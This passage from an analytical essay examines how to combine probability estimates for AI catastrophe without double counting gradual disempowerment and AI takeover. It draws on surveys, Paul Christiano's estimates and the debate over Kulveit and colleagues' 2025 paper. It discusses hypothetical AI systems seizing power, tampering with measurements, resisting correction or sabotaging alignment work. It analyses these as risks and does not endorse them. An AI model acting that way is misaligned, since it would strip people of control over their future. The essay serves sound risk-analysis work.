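Martin later had access to all the descriptions and sorted them by theme. Several themes are close to gradual disempowerment. Respondents described the gradual erosion of values, institutions and human capabilities; AI control without human oversight, as in a bureaucracy; and systems that achieve their assigned goals only superficially and cause unexpected harm. The last is hard to distinguish from part 1. The 18% figure is a lower bound for a second reason as well, because part 1 describes only one mechanism of erosion, AI systems pursuing measurable goals.

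Martin then built a new set of categories for catastrophes without an AI takeover. One of them, "Decay", covers structural failures that make civilisation fragile. In one of its stories, "Misaligned Metrics", unreliable AI spreads through medicine, diplomacy and public administration until the people running the world can no longer understand it. Someone who added an estimate for Decay to the survey's figure for part 1 could easily count that future twice. Martin rates Decay as the most plausible category but among the less severe, since it usually lacks a clear path to existential catastrophe. That is a reason to treat much of it as a risk factor.

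### When another catastrophe comes first

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for Superintelligence since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these respondents may now think other scenarios are more likely to happen first. The lower estimates therefore don't necessarily mean that respondents stopped believing in sudden jumps in AI capability.

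Suppose someone is convinced that a superintelligent system would destroy humanity, and expects one to be built in a few decades. They then learn about engineered pandemics and come to think that terrorists with AI tools will probably cause human extinction sooner. They still believe that superintelligence would be fatal and that people would build it if they survived long enough. But in many of the futures where they had expected superintelligence to destroy humanity, nobody would be left to build it, so they have to give that outcome a lower probability.

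This displacement differs from relabelling because the person now expects different events, but it too can leave the total risk unchanged. That happens if every future the pandemic ends would otherwise have ended in an AI takeover. The total rises only to the extent that the pandemic also occurs in futures that would otherwise have gone well.

The 69% may also reflect how respondents understood the question. If they took it to be about Superintelligence's share of all AI catastrophes, that share would fall whenever they added a new scenario to their list, even if the new scenario did nothing to prevent a superintelligence catastrophe. Most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey, so someone could have reported a lower share while giving a superintelligence catastrophe the same probability as before. The published results are not enough to distinguish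 among this effect, displacement, and a real change of mind about the technology.

Astral Codex Ten used the same reasoning to call the scores for war and misuse surprisingly low. Both need less advanced AI, so they could end the world before the conditions for superintelligence exist. One would expect them to score higher than superintelligence, even among people who accept every premise of the superintelligence story, but they scored about the same. Respondents may have thought that wars and terrorist attacks, however likely, would usually leave survivors who could rebuild.

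Displacement also makes shares a poor guide to what prevention would achieve. In 2023 a reader, Maxime Riche, matched each scenario to a field of work and inferred that improving cooperation was only about half as important as solving the hard version of AI alignment. Clarke objected that respondents had been very unsure, that the scenarios overlapped, and that one kind of work could make several scenarios less likely at once. Riche replied that the overlap between the three misaligned-AI scenarios and the other two did not seem large. That may be true of the survey's definitions, but the events themselves are more closely connected. Christiano expects the collapse in part 2 to begin during a crisis such as a war, so preventing the war might prevent or postpone the collapse. If people avert the catastrophe that would have come first, some of its probability shifts to the one that would have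 come next.

The survey's exclusion clause can count a catastrophe as a coup even when erosion came first. Suppose humans permanently lose their influence over twenty years, and AI systems then stage a coup that only completes the loss. The clause counts this case as a coup, although humanity had already lost its future. If the survey had instead counted whichever catastrophe came first, Part 1 would probably have scored higher, even with the respondents' beliefs unchanged.

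### From shares to total risk

Every number in the published summary is conditional on an AI catastrophe, so the survey can show little more than how respondents weighed the scenarios against each other under one set of rules. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% could give the same answers as someone who thinks it is 90%. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a catalogue of such studies, notes that the survey aimed to find which scenarios researchers considered most likely, not to estimate the probability of the risks.

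The unpublished paper apparently did contain totals. Astral Codex Ten reports a median of about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Finding the average probability of a quiet gradual catastrophe requires multiplying each person's total by their share for part 1 before averaging. Multiplying the 10% median by the 18% for part 1 gives 1.8%, which needn't match what respondents believed, even on average. For example, if one person gives 60% to catastrophe and 6% of that to part 1, and another gives 4% and 30%, their own estimates for part 1 are 3.6% and 1.2%, which average 2.4%. Multiplying their average total by their average share gives 5.8%.

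The condition was also unclear. The survey defined a catastrophe "due to AI" as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that well-behaved advanced AI would have prevented if it had been built. The authors had meant to include such cases and agreed that they should have said so. They guessed that few respondents had thought of this, though one recalled being unsure. Anyone who included these wars was dividing 100% among a larger set of catastrophes, and so would have given part 1 a smaller share than someone with the same opinion of AI who left them out.

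AI Impacts also lists a survey that asked 44 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would lose most of its potential value because humanity did too little technical safety research, and how likely because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. Both answers are absolute probabilities, so they don't need the separate estimate of the total that shares of 100% do. But unlike those shares, they can overlap. A future lost to a misaligned system that better research would have fixed belongs in both answers, so adding them counts it twice.

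### Later surveys

No later survey of comparable prominence seems to have asked how often erosion and takeover occur together. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks separately instead of dividing 100% among scenarios. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. On average, experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took additional precautions. Catastrophic harm here means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of existential.

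Those 18 figures add up to at least 180%, so the risks can't all be mutually exclusive. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If they mostly occurred together, it could be only slightly above 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. They add that some of the risks overlap, although their list "forced distinct labels". For instance, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

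Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, returned to exclusive categories and surveyed 241 language models. Kauk told the models that causes can interact but required them to choose exactly one primary cause. Loss of control over AI received 88% of the answers and competitive pressure 10%. Loss of control includes AI systems seeking power, while competitive pressure includes companies automating human labour until society depends on AI, which is much of what people mean by erosion. When dependence leads to a seizure of power, both categories apply, but the model has to pick one. The 10% for competitive pressure therefore has the same defect as the 18% for part 1. It is also weaker evidence, since Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what humans have written.

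The closest thing to a question about overlap concerns AI and non-AI risks, not gradual and sudden AI failure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some forecasters thought AI was so connected to other routes to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others, who attributed a smaller percentage of catastrophic risk to AI, thought the main non-AI dangers were largely independent of it.

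## Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates and how their parts overlap

Christiano, whose 2019 scenarios supplied two of the survey's five options, later published estimates of his own. In April 2023 he posted a short list of probabilities because people kept misquoting him. Its three main figures are 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for the death of most humans and 46% for a future that humanity has irreversibly messed up. They sum to 88%, but the events overlap heavily and Christiano never adds them. He splits each one into parts, which Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reproduced alongside some charts:

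- **Takeover, 22%.** Humans build AI systems that take over (15%), or the AI that humans build does not take over but builds smarter AI, and a takeover follows "some day further down the line" (7%).
- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, 20%.** They die because of a takeover (11%) or for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism (9%). "Powerful" means capable enough to make human labour obsolete.
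- **An irreversibly messed-up future within ten years of powerful AI, 46%.** This consists of takeover (22%), the deaths without takeover (9%) and other ways of going wrong during a period of very fast technological change (15%). Christiano's examples are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

### The arithmetic

Adding takeover to mass death gives 42%, which counts the 11% of futures with both twice. The addition rule gives:

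P(takeover or most humans die) = 22% + 20% − 11% = 31%

The other ways of going wrong involve neither event, so adding their full 15% brings the total to 46%. Christiano doesn't have to subtract anything because he starts with takeover and then adds only the part of each new item that he hasn't already counted.

His figures also imply a partition, which is easier to see as a table:

| | Most humans die within ten years | Most humans do not | Total |
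|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No takeover, but irreversibly messed up | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Not irreversibly messed up | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| **Total** | 20% | 80% | 100% |

Christiano estimated the overlap between takeover and mass death separately, at 11%. If the two were independent, both would happen in 4.4% of futures (22% of 20%), and the chance of at least one would be 37.6%. His estimate of the overlap is two and a half times the 4.4% figure because he thinks a takeover makes mass death much more likely, though not certain, since AI systems might care about humans a little.

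The zero in the table is less certain. Christiano told commenters that by "most" he meant more than half of humanity, and that he had computed the 46% by imprecisely treating such deaths as nearly the same as extinction. A war that killed 60% of people might leave survivors who rebuilt. If such wars accounted for 2 of the 9 points, the total would be 44%.

One reader was surprised by the 46% because they had thought Christiano's number was closer to 20% than to 50%. Anyone who had heard only his takeover estimate could make the same mistake, because more than half of the 46% involves no takeover.

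### Where gradual disempowerment would sit

Christiano's list has no line for gradual disempowerment, and adding one could double count some scenarios. He defines takeover by its outcome, a world governed by AI systems that do not share our values, and does not specify how fast it happens. A coup over a weekend and a handover lasting thirty years both qualify. His more recent wording, from a November 2026 lecture quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, doesn't mention speed either. He described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" as humans do today, and in which a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.

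Much of gradual disempowerment may therefore already be in the 22%. If companies and ministries hand their decisions to AI systems that humans built, and those systems end up in charge with goals of their own, that outcome counts toward the 15%, which Christiano says includes anything that happens before human cognitive labour is basically obsolete. If the first generation of AI systems behaves well but designs successors that slowly stop serving people, the outcome counts toward the 7%. Some slow declines will straddle the boundary between the 15% and the 7%, but the takeover total stays the same as long as each is counted only once.

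Other cases fit the final 15% better. Suppose each AI system does roughly what its owner asks, but competition between the owners pushes the economy and culture in a direction nobody wanted. It isn't obvious that AI systems "govern" such a world. If they don't, the result could still be a permanent dystopia or a society that has driven itself crazy. Permanent power concentration would also belong in the 15%, since the rulers are human. If erosion ends in a war that kills most people without a takeover, that outcome belongs in the 9%.

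The remaining 54% includes erosion that people could still reverse, as well as erosion that becomes irreversible more than ten years after powerful AI, unless it counts as a takeover. These late failures are the clearest source of new probability mass, because the 46% has a ten-year deadline and a slow process can miss it.

Suppose a reader accepts Christiano's list and gives gradual disempowerment a 10% probability. As an invented split, say 4 of those 10 percentage points describe slow takeovers, 3 describe dystopias in the final 15%, and 3 describe declines that finish after the ten-year deadline. The first 7 points are already in Christiano's total, so it should rise only from 46% to 49%, and including the other 3 removes the question's ten-year limit. Adding the full 10% would give 56% and count 7 points twice.

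A reader who gives 25% to a gradual catastrophe with no takeover and no mass death cannot consistently accept all of Christiano's figures. The final cell of the partition holds only 15%, so even if it contained nothing else, the reader would have to take at least 10 points from the 54% or change some of the other figures.

### Mismatched time windows

A commenter who had drawn a chart of the figures pointed out that they don't imply a 50% chance (11/22) that most humans die if AI takes over. The 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no stated deadline, so 50% is a lower bound. If a further 3% of futures contained a takeover that killed most people later than that, the conditional probability would be 14/22, or 64%.

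Christiano replied to a similar question that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views were not precise enough to distinguish the probability of takeover within that period from the overall probability. This makes it more reasonable for the 46%, which has a ten-year limit, to include the whole 22%. It doesn't resolve the problem with the 50%, because a takeover in the eighth year could be followed by mass death in the fifteenth.

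Christiano's 20% for most people dying and his 46% for an irreversibly bad future cover the same ten years, and he counts all of the 20% inside the 46%. This makes their ratio safer to use than some others. It implies that most people die within the ten years in about 43% of irreversibly bad futures.

Adding an entry for gradual disempowerment would raise the same problem. People tend to imagine it happening over decades, but the list covers only the ten years after powerful AI is built. An estimate "by 2100" cannot be added unless its author first works out how much of the probability falls within those ten years.

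### Very long but temporary dystopias

In a comment on Young's charts, yefreitor objected that "good future" and "irreversibly messed up future" don't cover every possibility. Yefreitor thought a dictatorship in which AI keeps one immortal person in power belonged in neither category. It could be dreadful for a very long time without being permanent, because the dictator might mellow over thousands of years or lose their mind.

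Christiano's list gives no probability for good futures, and "irreversibly messed up" and "not irreversibly messed up" together cover every outcome, so the objection applies to anyone who reads the remaining 54% as the chance that things go well. The difference matters for gradual disempowerment because a society might lose most of its influence for centuries and then recover it. Such a future would not count toward the 46%, however bad it was to live through. A reader who wants to include it needs a broader definition of catastrophe, and should expect a higher total from the change in definition alone.

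Another commenter avoided the problem by including a large catch-all. They gave 24% to takeover, 31% to doom of any kind, 36% to a fine outcome, and 33% to events not fitting any of their categories. The doom figure includes takeover, and the other three figures add up to 100%. If someone with these estimates later came across gradual disempowerment, they might recognise it as part of the 33%. Their stated probability of doom would rise, but mainly because they had not previously decided whether the unclassified futures were good or bad.

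### Half a significant figure

Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a similar point about AI researchers, who can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Raising the total from 46% to 49% to account for gradual disempowerment matters very little, because Christiano's own estimates ordinarily vary by far more than that from day to day. A reader who adopts his figures could reasonably leave the total at 46% and say that it now includes the gradual pathway. A 20-point increase would be significant, but it would need an argument that most of the added futures were previously counted in the other 54%.

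Overlaps are worth correcting even though the difference between 42% and 31% is within the range of Christiano's day-to-day variation. That variation goes in both directions, whereas double counting always raises the total, and by more as the list grows. Four new lines that each count 5 points twice add 20 points. The rules of probability also apply however rough the inputs are. If Christiano were more pessimistic one day and raised every cell, the futures with both takeover and mass death would still count only once.

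Christiano's estimates are not equally reliable. He wrote that only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI was really related to his day job, and that he wouldn't recommend deferring even to that. He had thought about the other questions only "a bit in passing", including the one behind the final 15%, which is where gradual disempowerment without a takeover would go. The two equal figures are therefore weak evidence about which risk deserves more work. One commenter saw the risk of people "going crazy" as a neglected opportunity, but wondered whether it might be harder to influence than takeover, since it comes later, when superhuman AI is already doing much of the work.

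### His estimates since 2023

Christiano has since given new estimates, but apparently no new breakdown. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and says these are not "precise or stable estimates".

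He gave several more figures that November. According to Wells, he told the lecture audience that takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development went as fast as possible. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as giving "maybe 20 percent" to a wider event, in which misaligned AI makes normal life impossible within a year through death, enslavement or collateral damage. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said that the risk of takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much.

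| Date | Event | Window | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Takeover | None stated | Includes efforts at prevention | 22% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | All things considered | 4% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | All things considered | 15% |
| November 2026 | Takeover | 3 years | Fastest possible development | About 50% |
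| November 2026 | Death, enslavement or collateral damage | 1 year | None stated | Maybe 20% |
| November 2026 | Takeover | 1 year | None stated | More like 10% than 1% |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reduces the last row to a round number. This doesn't necessarily mean that the estimate more than doubled from September's 4% in two months, because "more like 10% than 1%" could be a comparison of orders of magnitude. The midpoint would then be about 3%, and 4% would already be closer to 10% than to 1%.

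The newer figures don't simply replace the 22%. A 15% risk within three years is arithmetically compatible with a 22% risk overall, but only if little of the danger comes later. The coin flip resembles Christiano's 2023 estimate of about 50% for human-built AI taking over if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% given realistic efforts. But "no effort" and "as fast as possible" are different conditions, and he doubted at the time that "no effort" was fully coherent. He now describes the danger as much closer. In the September statement he attributes it to a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities, which could come from AI systems automating AI research.

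A one-year takeover estimate can include gradual disempowerment that is already in its last stage, but not disempowerment that would take another thirty years. Adding a long-run estimate of gradual disempowerment to Christiano's 10% would therefore double count less than adding it to his 22%. However, the sum would combine estimates over different time windows, and it would leave out every abrupt takeover after the first year.

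## The 2025 gradual disempowerment paper: a new risk or a new name?

Whether a list like Christiano's needs a separate line for gradual disempowerment depends on how much of the idea is new. In their January 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues presented gradual disempowerment as a danger that most work on AI catastrophe had left out. Several people who study AI risk replied that they had already been counting most of it under other headings.

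### The argument of the paper

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures now give people a fair amount of what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems directly when they vote or choose what to buy, and indirectly because the systems can't run without them. Firms need workers, and states need people who pay taxes and carry out orders. This indirect influence is easy to overlook because nobody has yet seen a society without it.

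If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, institutions lose a practical reason to keep people healthy, educated and content. People's direct influence over institutions weakens too. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented. Managers and officials who prefer to keep people involved lose ground to competitors who don't.

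Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people. For now, institutions rely on human employees, who may refuse an order or carry it out half-heartedly. AI systems could follow the same incentives more effectively.

Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be difficult to use one institution to repair another, say by having the state protect jobs, because the pressures spread. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and friendlier rules then increase its profits. If the economy, the state and culture drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to influence events or command resources, perhaps even the resources they need to stay alive. Kulveit and colleagues call that outcome an existential catastrophe.

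This argument is mostly about erosion and deals with catastrophe only at the end. The critics mostly accept that people will hand over a lot of work and many decisions to AI, but they doubt that this would leave every human without power.

### What is supposed to be new

Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with deliberate misuse of AI and with misaligned systems that act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, possibly after a period of deception. Gradual disempowerment requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor a coordinated bid for power. Their most disputed claim is that it could happen even if each AI system followed its designers' intentions.

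The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the paper and thinks it could have gone further. He argues that humans could be disempowered without AI systems disobeying, misunderstanding their instructions, revolting or conspiring. He suggests explicitly stating one more assumption, that owners will increasingly leave AI systems to act on their own because supervision slows things down, and that owners who insist on supervising will lose to those who don't.

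All these differences concern how humans lose power. Many people already use "takeover" to mean the end state, in which AI systems rather than people decide what happens. A year earlier, Eisenpress (2024) used nearly the same name, *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, for an article on whether an AI takeover could happen gradually. *Extreme power concentration*, a research agenda that assumes AI systems reliably do what their operators want, instead mentions gradual disempowerment alongside AI-enabled coups when discussing how power could end up in few hands. Kulveit and colleagues kept the contrast with abrupt takeover in their version for the 2025 ICML machine learning conference, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

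Readers may have already seen the futures in the 2025 paper described as a kind of takeover or power concentration. The paper also made the boundary between gradual and sudden disempowerment look sharper than it is. It cited Christiano's *What failure looks like* as a case against sudden disempowerment, but a commenter pointed out that half of that post describes sudden disempowerment.

### Davidson's objections

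Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about AI-enabled coups, spent a couple of days on the paper and published rough notes. He liked several of its points, especially that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that AI would remove this need. But he found that the most convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. He therefore treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at those two risks, not as an important third risk.

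His case begins with the economy, where human wages may disappear but people will still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied workers could push their pay down to the cost of running them. They would then have little to save, and governments could tax whatever was left. The result could be extreme inequality, but some humans would still be rich and powerful.

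People with money would also keep some control over culture. AI systems might produce most of what people read and watch, but people would choose what to consume, and those who chose badly would visibly do worse. As for the state, Davidson asks how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose their power if they could consult truthful, superintelligent advisers. Only a few dozen people would need to coordinate, and all would have strong selfish reasons to do so.

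Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though technical alignment has been solved. He guesses they are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

That guess leaves out the version Davidson finds most distinctive, in which AI systems don't seek power but don't serve people particularly well either. He tried to make the best case for it by imagining around 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. To stay competitive, people have to deploy AI systems that return a tiny amount of value to them and divert more than 99% to worthless ends of their own. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, those who object become a shrinking minority, and humanity wastes its future without anyone staging a coup.

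He found this more convincing than he had expected. His main doubt is whether AI could stay moderately misaligned for so long, since millions of AI systems would be researching alignment in the meantime. Systems aligned enough to help would soon make their successors better aligned, while if they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be ordinary power-seeking AI.

Davidson compares this scenario to Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, perhaps with somewhat better-aligned AI. Anyone whose definition of takeover covers Part I would therefore have to count this scenario as takeover too.

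### When is an AI system aligned?

Kulveit answered that much of the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. It could mean that an AI system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. It could also mean something far more ambitious, such as acting on what humanity would want after long reflection. Kulveit agrees that gradual disempowerment requires a failure of the ambitious kind of alignment, but thinks it could happen even with the modest kind.

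Davidson disagreed, saying that with modestly aligned AI he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. Another commenter pointed out that if AI systems were that well aligned, power-seeking wouldn't be much of a problem either. The comparison makes sense only if each scenario's probability already includes the chance that its conditions hold. For example, someone who gives alignment a 60% chance of being solved, and total disempowerment a 5% chance if it is, should compare 3%, not 5%, with their takeover estimate.

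The two sides also disagree about ownership. Kulveit points out that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and that people can own things in name without controlling them. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue on behalf of the monarch, who now has almost no control over it, though monarchs once had a good deal. Someone writing on Kulveit's behalf added that people can survive losing their savings while they can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

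A reader objected that British kings didn't lose their powers slowly and peacefully. Charles I was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way peacefully after seeing what had happened to others, including Louis XVI in France. The reader thought the equivalent for AI, violent takeovers in a few countries followed by bloodless surrenders in the rest, was much closer to the traditional picture of AI takeover. If so, even the paper's defenders have chosen an example that belongs to both G and S, the gradual and sudden catastrophes in the addition rule.

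One of Kulveit's co-authors argued that even leaders could lose power. A leader might agree to be rich and powerful for a century and then let their AI do as it pleases with what they controlled. The more people accept such bargains, the harder it becomes for others to refuse, because they need power now to have any later. Davidson replied that this story seemed to involve misalignment, since otherwise the leader could hand over to an AI that represented their interests. The co-author denied this, but added that his real worry was slightly different. He feared that safe systems might perform so much worse than unsafe ones that competition would stop people from using them, even after researchers had worked out how to build them.

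In that future, somebody has solved alignment, but most of the AI in use is misaligned. Davidson could count it as misalignment and the co-author could count it as gradual disempowerment, even if they agreed on everything that happens in it and how likely it is. Their lists would then divide the same total probability differently.

The co-author also objected that comparing the new scenario with takeover and coups set too high a standard, and that the relevant test was whether it was plausible enough to deserve attention. Davidson accepted the point and qualified his claim. But a scenario can be plausible enough to deserve attention and still add very little to the total probability of AI failure.

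### Would aligned AI be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented before reading the paper in detail, doubted that the scenario was plausible if individual AI systems could be aligned with their designers' intentions at little extra cost. He argued that people would ask their AI systems what was likely to happen under various arrangements and reject any in which every human would lose power. Shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their own power, and he expected that to be enough for some of them to succeed, even without generosity or cooperation.

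Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much control powerful individuals have today. Heads of government and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. Companies and states will develop and deploy most AI, so the systems may be aligned with those institutions, which are less aligned with humans than they seem. Kulveit imagines an AI adviser that confirms its user is being disempowered and explains that the remedy is massive government reform, but declines to help because destabilising the government would be illegal.

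The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes could see why people with good advice would avoid disaster, but he also suspected that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't make them wiser. Some people would rather avoid thinking about a problem or protect a cherished belief, and an obedient system could respect those preferences until it was too late. Greenblatt's argument still holds if at least some powerful people want to hear the truth. But Byrnes noted that a minority isn't always enough. If half the relevant decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to end a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

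A defender of the paper tried to isolate the disagreement with a simple model in which two groups compete for power. Group A asks its AI systems to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B asks for the same thing, but only if its humans are certain to stay in charge. The defender predicted that Group A would win and that Group A's humans would no longer be in control.

Greenblatt questioned why only one group could survive, and said the crux was whether B would lose power once or continually by staying in charge. If B loses a tenth of its power once, it keeps 90% of what it would otherwise have had. If it loses a tenth every year, it has only 12% left after 20 years. Neither side had evidence about which is closer to the truth. Finding out would probably help more in estimating the size of the new risk than debating its name.

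Greenblatt thought it quite plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflicts during a period of extremely rapid AI progress, and he also worried about power grabs by humans. He agreed that aligning AI to some arbitrary target at odds with humanity's interests could be an existential risk. But he objected that these dangers differ from the one in the paper and mostly call for different remedies. So scepticism about gradual disempowerment doesn't imply a low total probability of AI failure.

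A commenter on Mowshowitz's post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* raised a related objection. Mowshowitz had endorsed the paper's claim that technical success would not solve the problem. The commenter thought this wasn't quite accurate because of corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Corrigible systems would give people a way to reverse a bad handover, but people would still have to decide to use it, and competition might discourage them.

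David Duvenaud, another co-author, still defended the paper's central claim in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He argued that humans could lose control of the future even if AI faithfully followed its operators' goals, and he put the chance of "doom" by 2100, from all causes, at 70–80%.

### Disempowerment as a cause of takeover

An early commenter on the paper listed three conditions that would make its scenario less likely: AI systems don't lie egregiously or tamper with measurements, they don't get strong legal rights before people are confident in their alignment, and no global war breaks out that could destroy humanity. If these hold, owners and politicians stay aware of what their AI systems are doing and can change course. The commenter thought that if any condition fails, catastrophe could follow in many ways besides the one in the paper.

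A co-author mostly agreed about the three conditions but could imagine serious disempowerment without any of them fully breaking down. For example, AI systems could gain decision-making power without having legal rights, and a business can do a great deal of harm without telling an outright lie. The co-author conceded that the paper had not explained well enough how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover. Much of their interest in gradual disempowerment came from believing that it makes takeover more likely, much as a race between AI developers does, but more generally.

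Few people would list "racing between companies" as a catastrophe with its own probability. If disempowerment, like racing, matters because it makes takeover more likely, much of its effect should be counted as a risk factor within the takeover estimate.

### Entering the pathway in a ledger

Take a reader who first met the idea in October 2026. They may have seen CBS News report a researcher's description of it as "a civilization-scale problem", or read Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, which presents it as the result of people ceding more and more of their thinking and decisions to AI. Before that, they had divided 100 points among four outcomes. These numbers are invented:

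- AI takeover: 20
- Power concentration: 10
- Other catastrophe: 5
- No catastrophe: 65

Their total risk is 35%. Where they put the new pathway depends on what they meant by the old numbers.

| How the reader enters the pathway | Takeover | Power concentration | Other | Gradual, as its own line | No catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ledger | 20 | 10 | 5 | – | 65 | 35 |
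| Rename part of takeover | 12 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 65 | 35 |
| Name part of "other" | 20 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 65 | 35 |
| Treat erosion as a risk factor | 24 | 10 | 5 | – | 61 | 39 |
| Move points from "no catastrophe" | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 40 |
| Add a separate estimate of 10 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 55 | 45 |

**Renaming** suits a reader who has always used "takeover" for any future in which AI systems end up in charge. On reflection, they realize that 8 of their 20 points for takeover cover futures without a coup. Giving those points their own line leaves the total at 35, though it may change which work the reader wants to support. To check whether this case applies, the reader can ask whether, a year ago, they would have called it a takeover if companies and ministries had handed everything to AI and could no longer take it back.

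**Naming part of "other"** suits someone who had a vague sense that society might go wrong in ways they couldn't describe. After reading the paper, they move 3 of the 5 points in "other" to gradual disempowerment, and the total again stays at 35. That leaves 2 points for catastrophes nobody has described yet. They might think that is too few, especially after failing to think of this one, and raise "other" back to 5. The total would then be 38, but the extra 3 points would reflect humility about unknown dangers, not a higher probability of gradual disempowerment.

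**Treating erosion as a risk factor** follows the co-author's suggestion. The reader had estimated takeover while picturing a society that would resist it. They now think that by the time AI systems attempt it, people may have handed over much of what they would need to resist, so they raise takeover from 20 to 24. Erosion doesn't get its own line, because every catastrophe it contributes to here is a takeover. The total reaches 39 only if the extra takeovers happen in futures that would otherwise have gone well. If one of the 4 added points comes from futures where a human power grab would otherwise have come first, power concentration falls to 9 and the total is 38.

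**Moving points from "no catastrophe"** makes sense for someone who had assumed that solving alignment would make the future safe. If Kulveit and colleagues persuade them that 5 of the 65 percentage points they gave to "no catastrophe" belong to futures where humans are permanently powerless, their total probability of catastrophe rises from 35% to 40%. Davidson and Greenblatt dispute this move.

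A reader can combine these entries. For example, someone who raises takeover to 24 and also moves 5 points to a line for gradual disempowerment without takeover gets a total of 44. Nothing is counted twice as long as they keep takeovers off that line.

The last row of the table shows the most tempting mistake. A reader estimates the probability of gradual disempowerment at 10% without looking at the ledger, then adds it to the existing 35% to get 45%. That total is correct only if all 10 points were previously under "no catastrophe". If they were all already counted under other catastrophes, the total is still 35%. To find the right total, the reader has to sort the 10 points by where they were counted before. If 5 were under takeover, 2 in the catch-all and 3 under "no catastrophe", only the last 3 are added, and the total is 38%.

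Davidson's ratio leads to a similar figure. Takeover and power concentration together have 30 points, and a tenth of that is 3. If those 3 points were previously under "no catastrophe", the total rises to 38. But his wording could also mean ten times less likely than either risk alone, which would give 1 or 2 points. His guess also covers only worlds in which alignment has been solved, so a reader who finds his story about moderately misaligned AI plausible has to account for that too, though many people will already have included it in the 20.

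The ratio rule from the discussion of credence and partitions, which philosophers call reverse Bayesianism, gives another answer. If the new line gets 5 points, the others share 95 in their old proportions, which gives 19 for takeover, 9.5 for power concentration, 4.75 for "other" and 61.75 for no catastrophe, and the total risk is 38.25. But the reader first has to decide whether the new scenario subdivides an old cell or enlarges the space of possibilities. If it only subdivides takeover, the 5 points come out of the 20 and the total stays at 35, so applying the rule would add 3.25 points of risk only because part of takeover had been given a new name. This is hard to decide because a ledger with a catch-all covers every catastrophe in principle, so gradual disempowerment was already in "other". A reader who had never thought of it has to ask whether the original 5 points for "other" were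 meant to cover something like this.

People who give only one number have the same problem and less information for solving it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Someone in the second group may already have counted the gradual pathway, while someone who meant extinction has counted only the versions in which everybody dies.

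### Sorting by order or by intent

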